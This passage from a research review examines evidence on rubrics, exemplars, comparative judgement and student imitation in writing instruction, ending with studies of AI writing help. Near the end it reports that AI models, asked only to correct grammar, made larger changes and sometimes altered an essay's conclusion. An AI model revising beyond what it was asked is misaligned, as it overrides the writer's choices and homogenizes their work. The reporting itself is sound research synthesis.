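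The same twelve elements were taught in the unit, listed in the rubric, labelled in the exemplar and used for marking. A student whose rubric said "not yet" beside "transitional sentence" could add one and earn up to two points, even if the essay became no more convincing. Students in the unit-only group had learned about the same elements but had no list of the ones they had left out. Scores of this kind measure fairly well whether students can build the expected structure, but they are a poor measure of how well students argue.

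The same project has better evidence on that second matter. *Effects of formative feedback on argumentative writing in English*, by Peltzer, Lira Lorca and colleagues, covers all 294 students, including 92 who had only ordinary English lessons. Seven university students training to teach English used comparative judgement to score the overall quality of essays written on a separate topic before and after the unit. The group with the rubric and exemplar made large gains, which were mostly sustained twelve weeks after the unit. The judges compared whole essays instead of adding up points for twelve elements, so the students in this group had learned more than how to satisfy a checklist.

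### What rubrics achieve without a comparison to exemplars

Many more researchers have compared a rubric with no rubric. *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (2023) combined 54 effect sizes from 21 such studies. The average effect on students' work was 0.57, or 0.45 after a correction for journals probably publishing favourable results more readily. A separate calculation, from studies that measured students before and after, gave 0.38. These effects are similar in size to the gap between the rubric and exemplar groups in the proposal trial, but they measure how much better students do with a rubric than without one.

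Results also varied widely around the average, and their spread suggests that a new study could find a d anywhere from −0.56 to 1.70. The researchers tested eleven characteristics, including the students' age and gender and the number of criteria and levels in the rubric, and none accounted for the differences between students with and without a rubric.

Some studies of rubrics, like some studies of exemplars, test them together with other teaching methods. Andrade, Du and Wang (2008) found effects of 0.66 to 0.99 among primary-school writers, but those children also had a model piece of work, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric.

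For their 2025 follow-up, Jonsson and colleagues read the 15 strongest studies to see what the researchers had done in class. In the more successful ones, teachers usually explained what the rubric meant and how to use it. Students also produced work, assessed it or received feedback on it, and then revised it. In Andrade's study, for instance, children underlined a phrase in the rubric such as "clearly states an opinion" with a coloured pencil, then underlined the part of their draft that met it. If they found no such part, they wrote themselves a reminder for the final version. By contrast, in a study where teachers only posted a rubric in an online discussion forum, the effects ranged from −0.18 to 0.12.

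Some rubrics also left out what students most needed to know. In one study, fourth graders had to explain whether sugar dissolves faster as cubes or as loose crystals. Their rubric covered scientific words, the amount of detail and whether the answer made sense, so it didn't help children who did not know how sugar dissolves. A good sample answer would have supplied that knowledge, but only for that question.

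Jonsson and colleagues advise treating these patterns as hypotheses. In three of the six less successful studies, teachers also explained the rubric and students received feedback and revised, so these features do not guarantee success. The school trial by Lipnevich, Panadero and Calistro was the only one of the 15 in which students first saw the rubric after writing a draft, and it produced the largest effect. Introducing the rubric later may have helped, but one trial is not enough to tell. Teachers could also explain an exemplar and have students revise with it, so the recommendations do not favour rubrics over exemplars.

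### Did the rubric win because the researchers marked with it?

In the proposal trial, the researchers scored students' work with the same rubric they had given the rubric group. Some of its points were easy to earn. For grammar, the top level differs from the middle one only in requiring indented paragraphs. For format, a student moves from the middle level to the top by putting a running head and their university on the cover page in the required style. A student with the rubric could therefore gain two points in a few minutes, and the rubric group finished 1.7 points ahead of the exemplar group. The excellent exemplar also had a running head, but nothing in it indicated that this was worth a point.

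Lipnevich and colleagues rejected this explanation. They argue that if access to the marking scheme had produced the advantage, students who received both tools would have had it too, but those students' scores resembled the exemplar group's. This argument assumes that students with both tools used the rubric fully, yet they said they had concentrated on the excellent exemplar. They may have barely consulted the marking scheme, so their scores do not rule the explanation out.

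Researchers could test whether the rubric group wrote better proposals or only learned the marking scheme by scoring the revised drafts twice, once with the rubric and once by comparative judgement from people who have never seen it. If the group's lead disappeared in the second set of scores, its students would have learned only the marking scheme. The German results make it unlikely that the lead would disappear completely, since students given both a rubric and an exemplar did well under comparative judgement. But those students were compared with students who had neither, so the result does not show that a rubric beats an exemplar on holistic quality.

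A rubric's alignment with the marking scheme gives it an unfair advantage in a test of whether rubrics convey quality better than exemplars do. But a student who wants a good grade has good reason to prefer the rubric, because it determines the grade.

### Closer checking

Lipnevich and colleagues favour what they call mindfulness as the explanation for the rubric's lead. They argue that students with only a rubric had to check their own proposal against each requirement, whereas students with an exemplar could imitate it without checking that they understood the task. The comments about going "line by line" and making one's work "look like" the sample fit this explanation well. So does the study with coloured pencils, in which children had to search their own drafts for evidence.

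This account rests mainly on what students told their instructors afterwards, and only seven wrote their comments down. Nobody observed the students revising or compared which parts of the proposals they had changed. Still, closer checking would explain why students in the school trial learned to use exemplars better once teachers had shown them how, and why exemplars were then nearly as effective as the rubric. It also suggests that students could get the same benefit without a rubric, for example by comparing a draft with an exemplar paragraph by paragraph and asking what each part of the sample does and whether the draft does the same.

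This kind of checking is hard to separate from alignment with the marking scheme, because a student who checks a draft against the scheme does both at once. The two would produce the same scores in the proposal trial. A new assignment marked by different criteria would distinguish them, because only the habit of checking should carry over.

### Too much help, or help that students ignore

Students with both tools may have done less well because they were overloaded. Writers have limited attention, and a student who must read a ten-row rubric and three proposals has less of it left for the revision. Peltzer and colleagues use this to explain why comments seemed to cancel the gains of weaker writers. Writing in a foreign language already takes up much of these students' attention, and they had only 20 minutes to deal with a completed rubric, an exemplar and comments. Stronger writers, who need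 less effort to produce a correct sentence, coped better.

Overload explains the American proposal trial less well. Those students had five days and did not report struggling with the amount of material. They said they had chosen the exemplar and paid less attention to the rubric. If an easier tool draws students away from a more helpful one, adding an exemplar can lower scores even when nobody feels overwhelmed. The remedy would then be to make students use the rubric, whereas the remedy for overload would be to give them less material.

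In the German trial, students who received only a rubric and an exemplar made the largest gains, so the two do not always interfere with each other. Adding comments hurt the weaker writers. The German materials differed from the American ones in several ways that could matter. Students received one exemplar instead of three, their rubrics were already filled in, and the labels in the exemplar matched the rubric's rows. A student whose rubric was marked "not yet" beside "rebuttal" could find that label in the exemplar and read a rebuttal. The American students received the same kinds of document but had to make the connections themselves. Sadler's triplets, like the German labels, tie words to a particular sample. None of these trials compared linked and unlinked versions, so the labels may have mattered less than the ticks beside each student's own omissions.

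## Experiments that vary the exemplars: range of quality, annotation and timing

A teacher who uses exemplars has to choose whether to show only good work, whether to add notes, and whether students should see the samples before or after drafting. Researchers have run several experiments on the first choice, but teachers have little more than opinion to go on for the other two. Some of the experiments test whether students become better at judging work and others whether they produce better work, and an exercise can improve one without the other.

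### Why comparing samples should help

Psychologists have long studied how people learn from comparison, mostly with simpler material than essays. According to Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983), people who compare two things match up their parts, which makes it easier to notice what the things have in common and where the matching parts differ. *Learning from comPA(I)Ring exemplars* (Mombaers, Van Gasse and De Maeyer, 2024) reviews this research, including a study in which four-year-olds learned a new word better from two hats than from one. Those who saw two hats applied the word to a sombrero rather than to an igloo, although the igloo resembled the hats in shape and colour.

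*Applying Criteria to Examples or Learning by Comparison* (Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2018) cites similar findings with adults. Business students who compared two negotiation scenarios were more than twice as likely to negotiate using the strategy the scenarios illustrated as students who analysed each scenario separately. Medical students who compared X-rays of diseased patients with normal X-rays did better on a later diagnosis test than students who had seen only X-rays of diseased patients.

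Comparing examples taught the children with the hats what two members of a category share, and taught the medical students what separates one category from another. Essays allow both kinds of comparison. A student who reads only the good opening about Mill Street may decide that essays should begin with a local street. If the student also reads an equally good opening that begins with a national law on air pollution, they can see that the street isn't necessary and that in both openings each sentence gives a reason for the next. The weak opening about Mill Street uses many of the same facts as the good one, so the student can see that the facts alone do not account for the difference in quality.

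A contrast like this works only if students study the weaker sample, which the students in the American proposal trial mostly did not. What students look for also matters. Mombaers and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Alfieri and others, who found that people learned more from comparing similar cases than from studying cases one at a time, with a medium effect size. People learned most when they looked for similarities, and looking only for differences was counterproductive, perhaps because superficial differences distracted them. Other researchers found that people noticed more differences between two things after listing what the two had in common. A teacher who hands out a strong and a weak essay might therefore start by asking students what the essays have in common.

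### Good samples only, or a range

The clearest evidence for including weak samples comes from *Contrasting Case Instruction Can Improve Self-Assessment of Writing* (Lin-Siegler, Shaenfield and Elder, 2015), a small experiment with American sixth graders, who are about 11 years old. It randomly assigned 53 pupils in two history classrooms to discuss either a mix of well written and poorly written stories or only well written ones. The pupils who saw both kinds wrote better stories, understood the criteria more deeply and were better at identifying what needed improvement. However, they discussed the poor stories as part of the lesson, and the same stories might not have helped pupils who could skip them.

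A much larger experiment, reported in *Investigating the impacts of differentiated stimulus materials in a learning by evaluating activity* (Bartholomew, Yauney and colleagues, 2024), found no such advantage. In an introductory design course at an American university, 468 students worked in 112 groups on an eight-week project. Each group had to write a point-of-view statement, a short text that names a user, one of the user's needs, and an insight to guide the design.

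The course instructors had ranked 125 statements from the previous year by comparative judgement. Each group was randomly assigned to see statements from the top 31, the bottom 31 or the whole ranking. As homework before their group wrote its own statement, students chose the better statement in each of six pairs and typed a reason. At the end of the project, students on the course ranked the groups' final statements by comparing them in pairs.

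Bartholomew and colleagues expected the mixed set to work best and the weak set to lead students to aim lower. The average scores were 0.13 for groups that had seen only strong statements, −0.04 for the mixed set and −0.07 for the weak set, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.81). The gap between the strong and weak sets is a d of about 0.2. With about 37 groups in each condition, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the result does not rule out a moderate advantage for strong samples.

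The exercise also took less than 20 minutes, and any effect could have faded during the weeks of teaching and group work that followed. Bartholomew and colleagues suggest that the benefit of judging samples may not depend on their quality. They did not include a group that judged no samples, because earlier research had found that students who judged others' work before starting did better than students who did not.

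The quality of the samples affected how students judged. Some students who had seen only strong statements wrote "Both of these are poor", while some who had seen only weak ones wrote "Both of these were very good". Bartholomew and colleagues call this quality conditioning. Sadler described the same thing in markers whose expectations fall as they work through a pile of poor essays. A student who has seen only excellent work may be able to rank two pieces without knowing that both would pass easily. This is a reason to include work near the pass mark for students who need to know where it lies, even though the experiment found no effect on what students produced.

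Thorne, Mentzer and colleagues (2024) reviewed 33 articles in *A systematic literature review of student evaluation of peer exemplars* and found little research on which quality of sample to show. Many researchers have given advice on this without testing it. Hendry and Tomitsch, for example, leave out failed work because they think it draws attention to what to avoid instead of what to aim for. Students in courses that left it out asked to see it.

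Thorne and colleagues also suggest that none of the studies in which students' work improved used a low-quality sample. That pattern is unreliable because one of the studies they count is the 2018 experiment by Bouwer and colleagues, whose samples ranged from very low to very high quality and whose effect on students' writing was not significant. The review also compares separate courses, which differed in many ways besides the samples.

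### Similar pairs and contrasting pairs

Mombaers and colleagues tested several kinds of comparison in an experiment with 77 Belgian pupils aged 15 to 17. Each pupil wrote an argumentative text about whether zoos should keep animals, then spent 30 minutes on six texts that other pupils had written on the same question. The pupils were randomly assigned one of four booklets. One presented the texts singly and asked what was good and not so good about each. Another presented similar pairs and asked what the two texts had in common. The other two presented pairs and asked for both similarities and differences. In one of these, the paired texts differed mainly in one or two parts of the argument, such as a rebuttal (a "near miss"). In the other, they differed in many respects, and the weaker text in each pair was much worse.

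Before and after the exercise, pupils listed what a friend should include in a good argumentative text. Harder elements earned more points, so listing a counterargument was worth four points and listing a conclusion was worth fewer.

| Texts | Average quality of the texts | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 73% | 8.1 | 13.0 | 4.9 |
| Similar pairs | 74% | 8.6 | 12.7 | 4.1 |
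| Near-miss pairs | 64% | 8.8 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| Contrasting pairs | 54% | 9.7 | 11.5 | 1.8 |

Only the first two gains were statistically significant. The four groups did not differ significantly from each other after the exercise, so the experiment does not support the idea that contrast teaches more. With about 20 pupils in each group, though, it could have missed a real difference.

The test may have disadvantaged pupils who read contrasting pairs. It counted the elements pupils could name, and weak texts are weak partly because they lack some of these elements. Pupils with contrasting pairs read three texts that scored 33% on average, so they had fewer elements to find than pupils who read six fairly good texts. Contrasting pairs should mainly teach pupils to tell a convincing rebuttal from a feeble one, which a list of elements does not measure. The booklets also asked different questions,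 which may explain some of the differences between groups.

In *Unlocking Genre Knowledge Through Text Exemplar*, Mombaers, Van Gasse and De Maeyer (2025) compared the two more successful booklets and also measured essay quality. They assigned whole classes to conditions, with 158 pupils from 18 class groups in five Flemish schools. Teachers first taught the elements of an argument by asking questions about one sample text or a pair of similar ones. Pupils then analysed six more texts, singly or in similar pairs. They wrote essays on zoos before the lessons, on voting at 16 afterwards, and on stress at school four to six weeks later.

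After the lessons, pupils in both conditions could list many more elements, a gain of about 0.8 standard deviations. Only the pupils who had compared pairs improved their essays, by about half a standard deviation. But these pupils had started about a third of a standard deviation behind the others, so the two groups' essays were about equally good after the lessons. Comparing pairs may have helped these pupils write better, or they may have had more room to improve.

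Mombaers and colleagues think that knowledge transfers to writing more smoothly when pupils compare similar texts. Another explanation, based on Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge, is that comparison could have taught pupils something they could use in writing but could not list. The finding also fits Sadler's recommendation to show several pieces at the same level, since the texts in each similar pair had nearly equal scores.

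All these texts were student work that Mombaers and colleagues selected from 165 essays and partly rewrote so that they contained the right elements and no distracting errors. Sadler doubted that a teacher could collect essays that differ only in coherence. An AI tool could now produce such a set quickly by rewriting one essay to remove a single feature. No experiment on contrast has used samples written by AI, so nobody knows whether students would learn more from such pairs, though the near-miss group's small gains give some reason for doubt.

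### Judging better without producing better

Bouwer and colleagues tested whether it helps students more to compare samples or to score them one at a time against criteria. The participants were 40 business students at a Flemish college who were about to write a five-paragraph essay in English. They first spent half an hour judging ten essays by the previous year's class. Half of them scored each essay on four sets of criteria: content and structure, grammar, coherence, and vocabulary. The other half saw the essays in pairs and picked the better one, with the same criteria available for reference. Both groups could comment on the essays' strengths and weaknesses.

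The two groups' judgements were similarly reliable (0.80 with the criteria and 0.83 with pairs) and their scores correlated at 0.87, but the groups criticised different things.

| Criticisms that mentioned | Criteria group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Content and structure | 57% | 76% |
| Coherence | 21% | 21% |
| Grammar | 32% | 13% |
| Vocabulary | 31% | 10% |

The criteria group probably commented on grammar because the form asked for a grammar score. Students who had to decide which essay was better overall paid more attention to what the essay said and how it was organised. Comments on strengths did not differ in this way.

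All the students then had up to 90 minutes to write their own essays. Nine assessors compared the essays in pairs, and essays from the comparison group scored 0.62 higher on average. An average essay from that group would therefore beat an average essay from the criteria group about 65% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. The effect size was 0.40, but it was not significant with 20 students in each group (p = 0.21), and the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 1.0. Bouwer and colleagues calculate that a reliable test would need 98 students in each group.

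The comparison group's advantage, if it is real, may come from seeing more samples. A comparison took 2.9 minutes and scoring a single essay took 5.6 minutes, so the comparison group typically saw all ten essays twice while the criteria group got through five. Both groups saw essays of varying quality, and no group wrote without seeing any, so the experiment cannot show how much the samples themselves helped.

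Students may need more than one session of learning to judge work before their own work improves. Thorne and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Kean in which students repeatedly evaluated each other's work. After the second week, most could neither identify quality in others' work nor produce it in their own. By the fifth week, after more practice and discussion, they could do both. Kean did not compare them with students who had no such practice, so ordinary teaching over the five weeks may explain part of the improvement.

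In the 2025 experiment by Mombaers and colleagues, the gains in knowledge lasted longer than the gains in writing. Four to six weeks after the lessons, pupils could still list as many elements of an essay as they had right afterward, but their essays on school stress scored lower than their first essays, which were on zoos. Stress may have been a harder topic, and 66 of the final essays were missing. Right after the lessons, knowledge scores correlated only weakly with essay scores (0.16), so pupils who could list more elements did not necessarily write better essays.

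Some students have trouble judging quality in the first place. *Improving Student Design Through Critical Evaluation* (Jackson, Mentzer and colleagues, 2025) reports on four years of work with ninth-grade engineering classes in Georgia. Pupils compared pairs of designs or images before starting their own projects, and each class then discussed the choices. The pupils' written reasons were short and mostly about surface features. To check whether writing was the obstacle, the researchers asked pupils to think aloud, but the spoken reasons covered the same narrow range.

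Jackson and colleagues also note that good presentation strongly predicts which idea students prefer, even when a software fault caused the bad presentation. This supports Warwick's practice of putting all the sample essays in the same font. Teachers in Georgia said that pupils' projects had improved, but in 2025 the researchers were still analysing whether they had.

### Plain or annotated

Notes could point out a feature that a student would miss, show how much it counted, and prevent a wrong conclusion, such as that the essay passed because of its length. This is why Sadler's triplets need a written reason. But notes could also replace the student's own thinking. A student who reads "clear thesis, +2" in the margin doesn't need to ask what makes the thesis clear, and may remember only that an essay needs a clear thesis.

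To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to give some students exemplars with notes and others the same exemplars without notes. No published experiment seems to have done this. Comparing the American, Italian and German trials cannot answer this question, because their students, tasks and marking differed as well as their notes.

The closest evidence on annotation comes from studies of teachers' explanations, which do much the same job as notes. Mombaers and colleagues cite Abbuhl (2011) and Charney and Carlson (1995), who found that students did not write well enough after only studying model texts. Abbuhl concluded that teachers need to explain the texts' features. Mombaers and colleagues say their 2024 experiment contradicts this, because its pupils learned from texts without any instruction. But that experiment tested what pupils could list, while the earlier studies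 tested what students could write, so both findings may be right. In the 2025 experiment, teachers did explain the elements, but pupils who studied texts one at a time still did not write better essays, so explanation alone evidently does not guarantee improvement.

The experiment by Bouwer and colleagues offers indirect evidence on whether notes turn a sample into a checklist. Its criteria group scored essays heading by heading and criticised grammar and vocabulary more than the comparison group did. Notes that follow a rubric row by row might similarly draw attention to small faults, which would fit the complaint of the eleven students in the study by Bell and colleagues who found annotated exemplars too prescriptive. A note about the whole essay, such as "the evidence only just makes up for the poor order", would be harder to use as a checklist because the reader has to weigh one thing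 against another. But nobody has tested the two kinds of note against each other.

Students in the comparison group told Bouwer and colleagues that they wanted some sign of whether they had chosen correctly. A teacher can provide this by having students judge unannotated exemplars first and giving them the annotated copies afterwards, as the tutors at Oxford Brookes did. Thorne and colleagues quote a student who said that, while waiting for the teacher's explanation after marking, "the suspense was killing you". This order seems sensible because students have to think before they read the answer, but the evidence for it is limited to student comments like these.

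### Before or after a first draft

Students can use exemplars to plan their work if they read them before writing, or to check it if they read them afterwards. In their review, To, Panadero and Carless advise having students write a draft first, arguing that this gives them something to compare with the exemplars. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Working with exemplars* (2026), a guide for its teachers, also makes this comparison the main part of the exercise. Groups of students first agree on what a good assignment requires and when they would consider it satisfactory, then compare their own work with the examples, looking for strengths and weaknesses. The guide reports no evidence that students do better this way.

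No experiment described so far varied when students saw the samples. Bouwer and colleagues and Bartholomew and colleagues showed them before students began, the American trials after a first draft, and Mombaers and colleagues between essays. Comparing results across these studies would confuse the effect of timing with the effects of the studies' other differences.

Pupils can also see samples partway through a task. In a 2018 experiment by Bartholomew and others, cited by Bouwer and colleagues, middle-school pupils who compared pairs of classmates' designs during a project outperformed those who only shared and discussed their work. This suggests that judging other people's work can still help once a project is under way, though it doesn't show whether doing so at the start would have helped more.

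The best time to show exemplars may depend on what students lack. Students who have never seen a point-of-view statement can hardly draft one, while those who have written many essays but don't know the level expected lose little by drafting first. If so, an experiment with only one of these groups would give misleading results for the other.

A fair test would also have to give everyone the same total time. For example, one group could read samples for 30 minutes and write for 90, while another wrote for 60 minutes, read the same samples for 30 and revised for 30. Markers who did not know which group a student was in would compare the finished essays, and every student would write a second essay on a new topic without samples. The first essays would show which order helps more with the current task and how much each group borrowed from the samples, while the second essays would show which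 order taught students something they could use again.

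## Studies of imitation: what students copy from exemplars

Students may imitate any sample a teacher chooses. They can copy its words, borrow its content, adopt its structure or match its quality. Suppose a student has studied the first opening about Mill Street and must now write about whether the town library should open on Sundays. The student copies words by writing "Visitor figures from three other libraries can be used to test that prediction", which is a sentence from the sample with two words changed. The student borrows content by arguing that most Sunday visitors would arrive on foot. To adopt the structure, the student would describe a local event, explain it, extend the explanation to the whole town and propose a test. To match the quality, the student could write this:

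> A Sunday in term time should draw about sixty visitors, which is more than the library gets on a Monday. Staff expect few because last summer's trial drew only thirty a day, but the trial ran in August, when weekday visits fall by half.

This opening is about as good as the one about Mill Street because each sentence depends on the one before, though the two share no sentence, fact or plan. Teachers who hand out exemplars want students to imitate them in this way. In some genres they also want students to copy the structure. Laboratory reports follow a fixed order, so a student who copies the order of a good one has learned part of the standard.

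The four kinds are not equally easy to detect. Plagiarism software finds copied words, but researchers have to compare the facts and arguments in each text to find borrowed content. Matching the quality of a sample is hardest to establish, since a good essay written with the exemplar at hand may owe its quality to borrowing. A new task without the exemplar is a better test.

### The objection and Sadler's three replies

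In the 1989 article, Sadler considers the worry that students will copy exemplars and produce stereotyped work. Sadler first replies that students need several exemplars at each level anyway, and that a student who has learned from them that good work takes different forms has no single text to copy. This assumes that students study all the samples they receive. In the American proposal trial, most students worked from the best of three samples, but the trial did not test Sadler's advice because each sample showed a different level.

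Sadler also doubts that originality develops best in complete freedom, because creative people mostly know their genre thoroughly and so know when they can break its rules. This is plausible for experienced writers, but students who need exemplars are usually new to the genre. An exemplar may therefore make a student's next essay more conventional, even if it contributes to originality years later.

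Sadler argues, from the experience of many teachers, that students may learn something valuable even from slavish copying, and that the teacher can wean them off it afterwards. Emulation is one of the oldest teaching methods. Roman teachers of rhetoric had students analyse a model speech and then compose their own with the same merits. Researchers can test this claim about copying by checking whether students who copied do better later, when they have nothing to copy from.

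### What students take from model texts

Charney and Carlson's 1995 experiment is the most direct test of what students borrow. Ninety-five psychology students wrote the method section of a research report. Each received a set of facts, some irrelevant, about one of two experiments. A control group of 22 wrote without seeing any samples. The other 73 first saw three method sections written by students, either all good or one good, one moderate and one poor. Half of the students given each set also saw the samples' grades.

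All the students had the same facts to choose from, so Charney and Carlson could see which ones each student used. Students were more likely to include a fact if they had seen it in a sample. The effect was smaller for facts that appeared only in the moderate or poor samples, so students seem to have borrowed with some judgement. But repetition might explain part of this difference, since students with three good samples could have read the same fact three times.

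On the harder of the two topics, students who had seen samples included more of the essential facts than the control group, and also more unnecessary ones. The unnecessary facts are the clearest sign of copying, because a student who had learned only what a good method section requires would have left them out.

The borrowing did not make the texts worse overall. Raters judged that students who had seen samples wrote better organised texts than the control group. Whether the samples were all good or carried grades made no consistent difference, and students seemed able to tell which samples were better without the grades.

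Charney and Carlson counted facts and did not measure how similar the texts were, but texts overlap more when more students include the same facts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of students mention a certain fact unaided and 60% mention it after seeing samples. If students decide independently, the chance that two of them both mention it rises from 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. This overlap is welcome in a method section if the fact is essential, because other researchers need it to repeat the experiment. It would be a loss in an essay on closing the town centre, which a student can argue well in many ways.

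Younger writers seem to pick up smaller features of exemplars. *Examining the Role of Model Texts in Writing Instruction* (Peloghitis and Ferreira, 2018) reviews several studies, including a 1984 study in which Bereiter and Scardamalia concluded that models helped pupils with particular elements of language and content but did little to teach them the overall form of a text. Crinon and Legros later found that young writers who used models put more detail into their stories. The university students' better organisation may be due to their age, or to the conventional order of a method section, which is easy to see.

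Second-language learners also notice words first. In *The Use of Models as a Form of Written Feedback* (Martínez Esteban and Roca de Larios, 2010), Spanish secondary-school pupils wrote stories in English from a set of pictures, compared them with two versions by native speakers, and then revised them. They noticed mainly problems with vocabulary. A pupil who did not know a word while writing will recognise it at once in the model, but a better way of building up the story is harder to spot. The pupils drafted before seeing the models, as To, Panadero and Carless recommend, so drafting first does not by itself direct attention to structure.

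Teaching can direct students' imitation towards how a text is organised. In a 1998 experiment by Henry and Roseberry, also described by Peloghitis and Ferreira, second-language learners wrote tourist information. One group read several sample texts, analysed their organisation and language, and corrected flawed versions of them. The other did ordinary grammar exercises. After three weeks, the first group had improved considerably in organisation, cohesion and persuasiveness, while the second had not improved significantly. Because the grammar group had neither the samples nor the analysis, the experiment cannot show how much the samples alone contributed.

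In a 1994 study, Stolarek gave 143 first-year students and 21 writing teachers at an American university either a description of a type of text, a fuller explanation of it, a model, or a model with one of the other two. Those who received a model with a description or explanation did better than those who received only one of the three. This result supports Sadler's early view that exemplars and descriptions work best together. But the features Stolarek examined included paragraph format, use of the third person and amount of detail, so a writer could do well by copying the form.

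### Models as templates and models as choices

Many language teachers have seen students copy models whole or follow them too closely. According to *Using Models in the Second-Language Writing Classroom* (2019), some of these teachers came to believe it was best to stop using models. Peloghitis and Ferreira report a related concern that students treat a model as the only correct format and apply it too literally to a task it does not fit.

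A template can still be useful to a beginner. Macbeth found in 2010 that models gave less proficient second-language writers the support they needed to write thesis statements, topic sentences and supporting sentences. The resulting essays tend to be simplified and artificial. Macbeth therefore advises teachers to help students progress to using the same features for their own purposes, which is the weaning that Sadler had in mind.

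A teacher can present the same exemplar as a sequence to follow or as a set of choices to question. With the first opening about Mill Street, one teacher might tell the class to begin with a local event, explain it and then generalise. Another might ask why the writer gave the traffic figures before the survey, and have students try the reverse order. Students who try both orders learn that the writer chose one and that the choice affects the essay. Smyth and Carless saw versions of both approaches in Hong Kong but did not study the essays students wrote afterwards, so it is unknown whether the second approach leads to more varied writing.

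Keeping exemplars from students does not stop them from copying. Jones and Freeman (2003) studied reports by first-year physics students, many of whom were not native speakers of English, and found that the students tended to take model sentences from any text they could find on the topic. Jones and Freeman argue that for certain kinds of text, many forms of copying are legitimate ways for novices to learn, but that copying can become a problem when the models are inappropriate. A teacher who withholds good samples to prevent copying may leave students to copy worse ones.

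Some evidence supports Sadler's claim that students learn from imitation. Students in the German trial who had revised with an ideal essay beside them, which invites copying, later did better on a new topic than students who had revised without help. They could not reuse the ideal essay's facts on the new topic, but they may have reused its structure, which the marking rewarded. Models seem to teach less without explicit instruction. In Abbuhl's experiment, students who received only models were still behind those who also received explicit instruction when both groups wrote a second essay a week later.

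### AI text as a sample on demand

A student can now ask an AI model for a complete answer to the exact question they were set. This answer is easier to copy than an exemplar, because it is already on the right topic and the student can ask for as much of it as they like. It is not strictly an exemplar, since nobody has chosen it to show a stated level of quality.

Several experiments have found that help from AI models makes people's work more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone or with one of two AI models. Essays written with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, resembled each other more and varied less in words and content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises two more experiments. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from an AI model made individual stories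 better but more similar to each other. Anderson and colleagues found the same increase in similarity when people used a language model to generate ideas, even though each person felt more productive. A teacher who reads one piece at a time would notice the improvement but could easily miss the similarity.

The convergence arises partly because AI models tend to give different people similar suggestions. One analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, also described in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, found that each additional essay by a person contributed more new ideas than each additional essay by GPT-4.

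More access to AI may also bring a student's essay closer to the AI's own text, though the direct evidence is weak. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 24 American students to write a short essay with no AI, with three requests to an AI model, or with as many requests as they liked. The essay topic was whether students should choose subjects that interest them over those that lead to jobs. Software then compared each essay with the AI's replies to that student using cosine similarity, which approaches 1 as two texts become closer in meaning.

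The average was 0.55 with unlimited access and 0.44 with limited access. With eight students in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The limited group's assistant also had instructions to give only short, general guidance, so those students had less text to copy. Grades were almost the same in all three groups, at 88% to 89%. Christenson and colleagues did not measure whether the students' essays resembled one another.

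A larger experiment measured convergence between essays and found none. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly chose which students could use AI. The share of text that a detector classified as AI-written was 22 percentage points higher in the group with access to AI, and graders rated that group's essays 0.34 standard deviations better. Yet the average similarity between essays was 0.788 in the control group and only 0.003 higher in the AI group.

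Contractor and Reyes suggest that their open-ended questions allowed many valid answers, whereas people who use AI for other tasks converge on the same suggestions. This explanation is doubtful, because short stories are even more open-ended and Doshi and Hauser's stories converged. The shared reading may matter more. All the students on a topic received a link to the same introductory text, and the control group's essays resembled that text (0.814) even more than they resembled each other. Essays that already share a source have less room to become more alike. In addition, most students who used AI had it explain ideas rather than draft the essay.

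How students use the AI seems to make a large difference. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use an AI model. When the researchers mapped the essays by meaning, the essays by people who had the AI write much of the text formed a tight cluster apart from the others. The essays by people who used it only for information or advice, or not at all, were as spread out as those written without access. The participants chose how much to use the AI, so some of the difference may come from differences between the people.

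Heavy users also took a neutral position about 69% more often than people without AI. Like the unnecessary facts in Charney and Carlson's experiment, this is further evidence of copying. Neutrality does not make an essay on this question better, so learning what a good essay looks like would not have made so many writers neutral. The heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the control group.

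Writing a draft first may not protect a student who then asks an AI model to revise it. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, along with an expert's comments on each. They asked three AI models to revise the essays and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students had made small changes in varied directions. The models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when asked to correct only the grammar, and sometimes changed an essay's conclusion.

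The experiment by Contractor and Reyes also bears on Sadler's third reply, because all the students wrote another essay a week later without AI. Of those who had used AI, 9% had it do the work for them. Their first essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, and their second essays scored slightly below. These were only a handful of students, and they had chosen to work this way, but the reversal is large. Students who had used the AI to explain things kept a small advantage on the second essay, although it could be chance. Sadler was writing about students who had to read a sample to copy it, whereas a student can paste in an AI's essay without reading it.

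Contractor and Reyes gave participants in the AI group access to GPT-4o, and the people who wrote about money and happiness used a smaller version of that model. Both models are well behind those that students use now. A stronger model might give different students more varied suggestions, or it might write so well that more students have it write the whole essay.

### When students are most likely to copy

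If Sadler is right, students with one sample should copy more than students with several at the same level. An experiment on AI help offers an indirect test. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had 247 people write two short essays with no AI, with one AI assistant, or with two assistants built on different models. The two assistants had different roles, such as suggesting counterarguments or checking the logic. Working with one assistant improved the essays about as much as working with two.

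| Help | Average similarity of ideas between writers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| One assistant | 0.748 |
| Two assistants with different roles | 0.737 |

Using one assistant made the writers' ideas slightly but significantly more alike, while using two did not. This fits Sadler's reply, since writers with two sources of suggestions did not all move in the same direction. But the direct difference between one assistant and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065), and the pair differed from the single assistant in their roles as well as their number. The assistants also gave short comments rather than finished essays. Kumar and colleagues note that some people found two sets of suggestions distracting, and several exemplars might have the same drawback.

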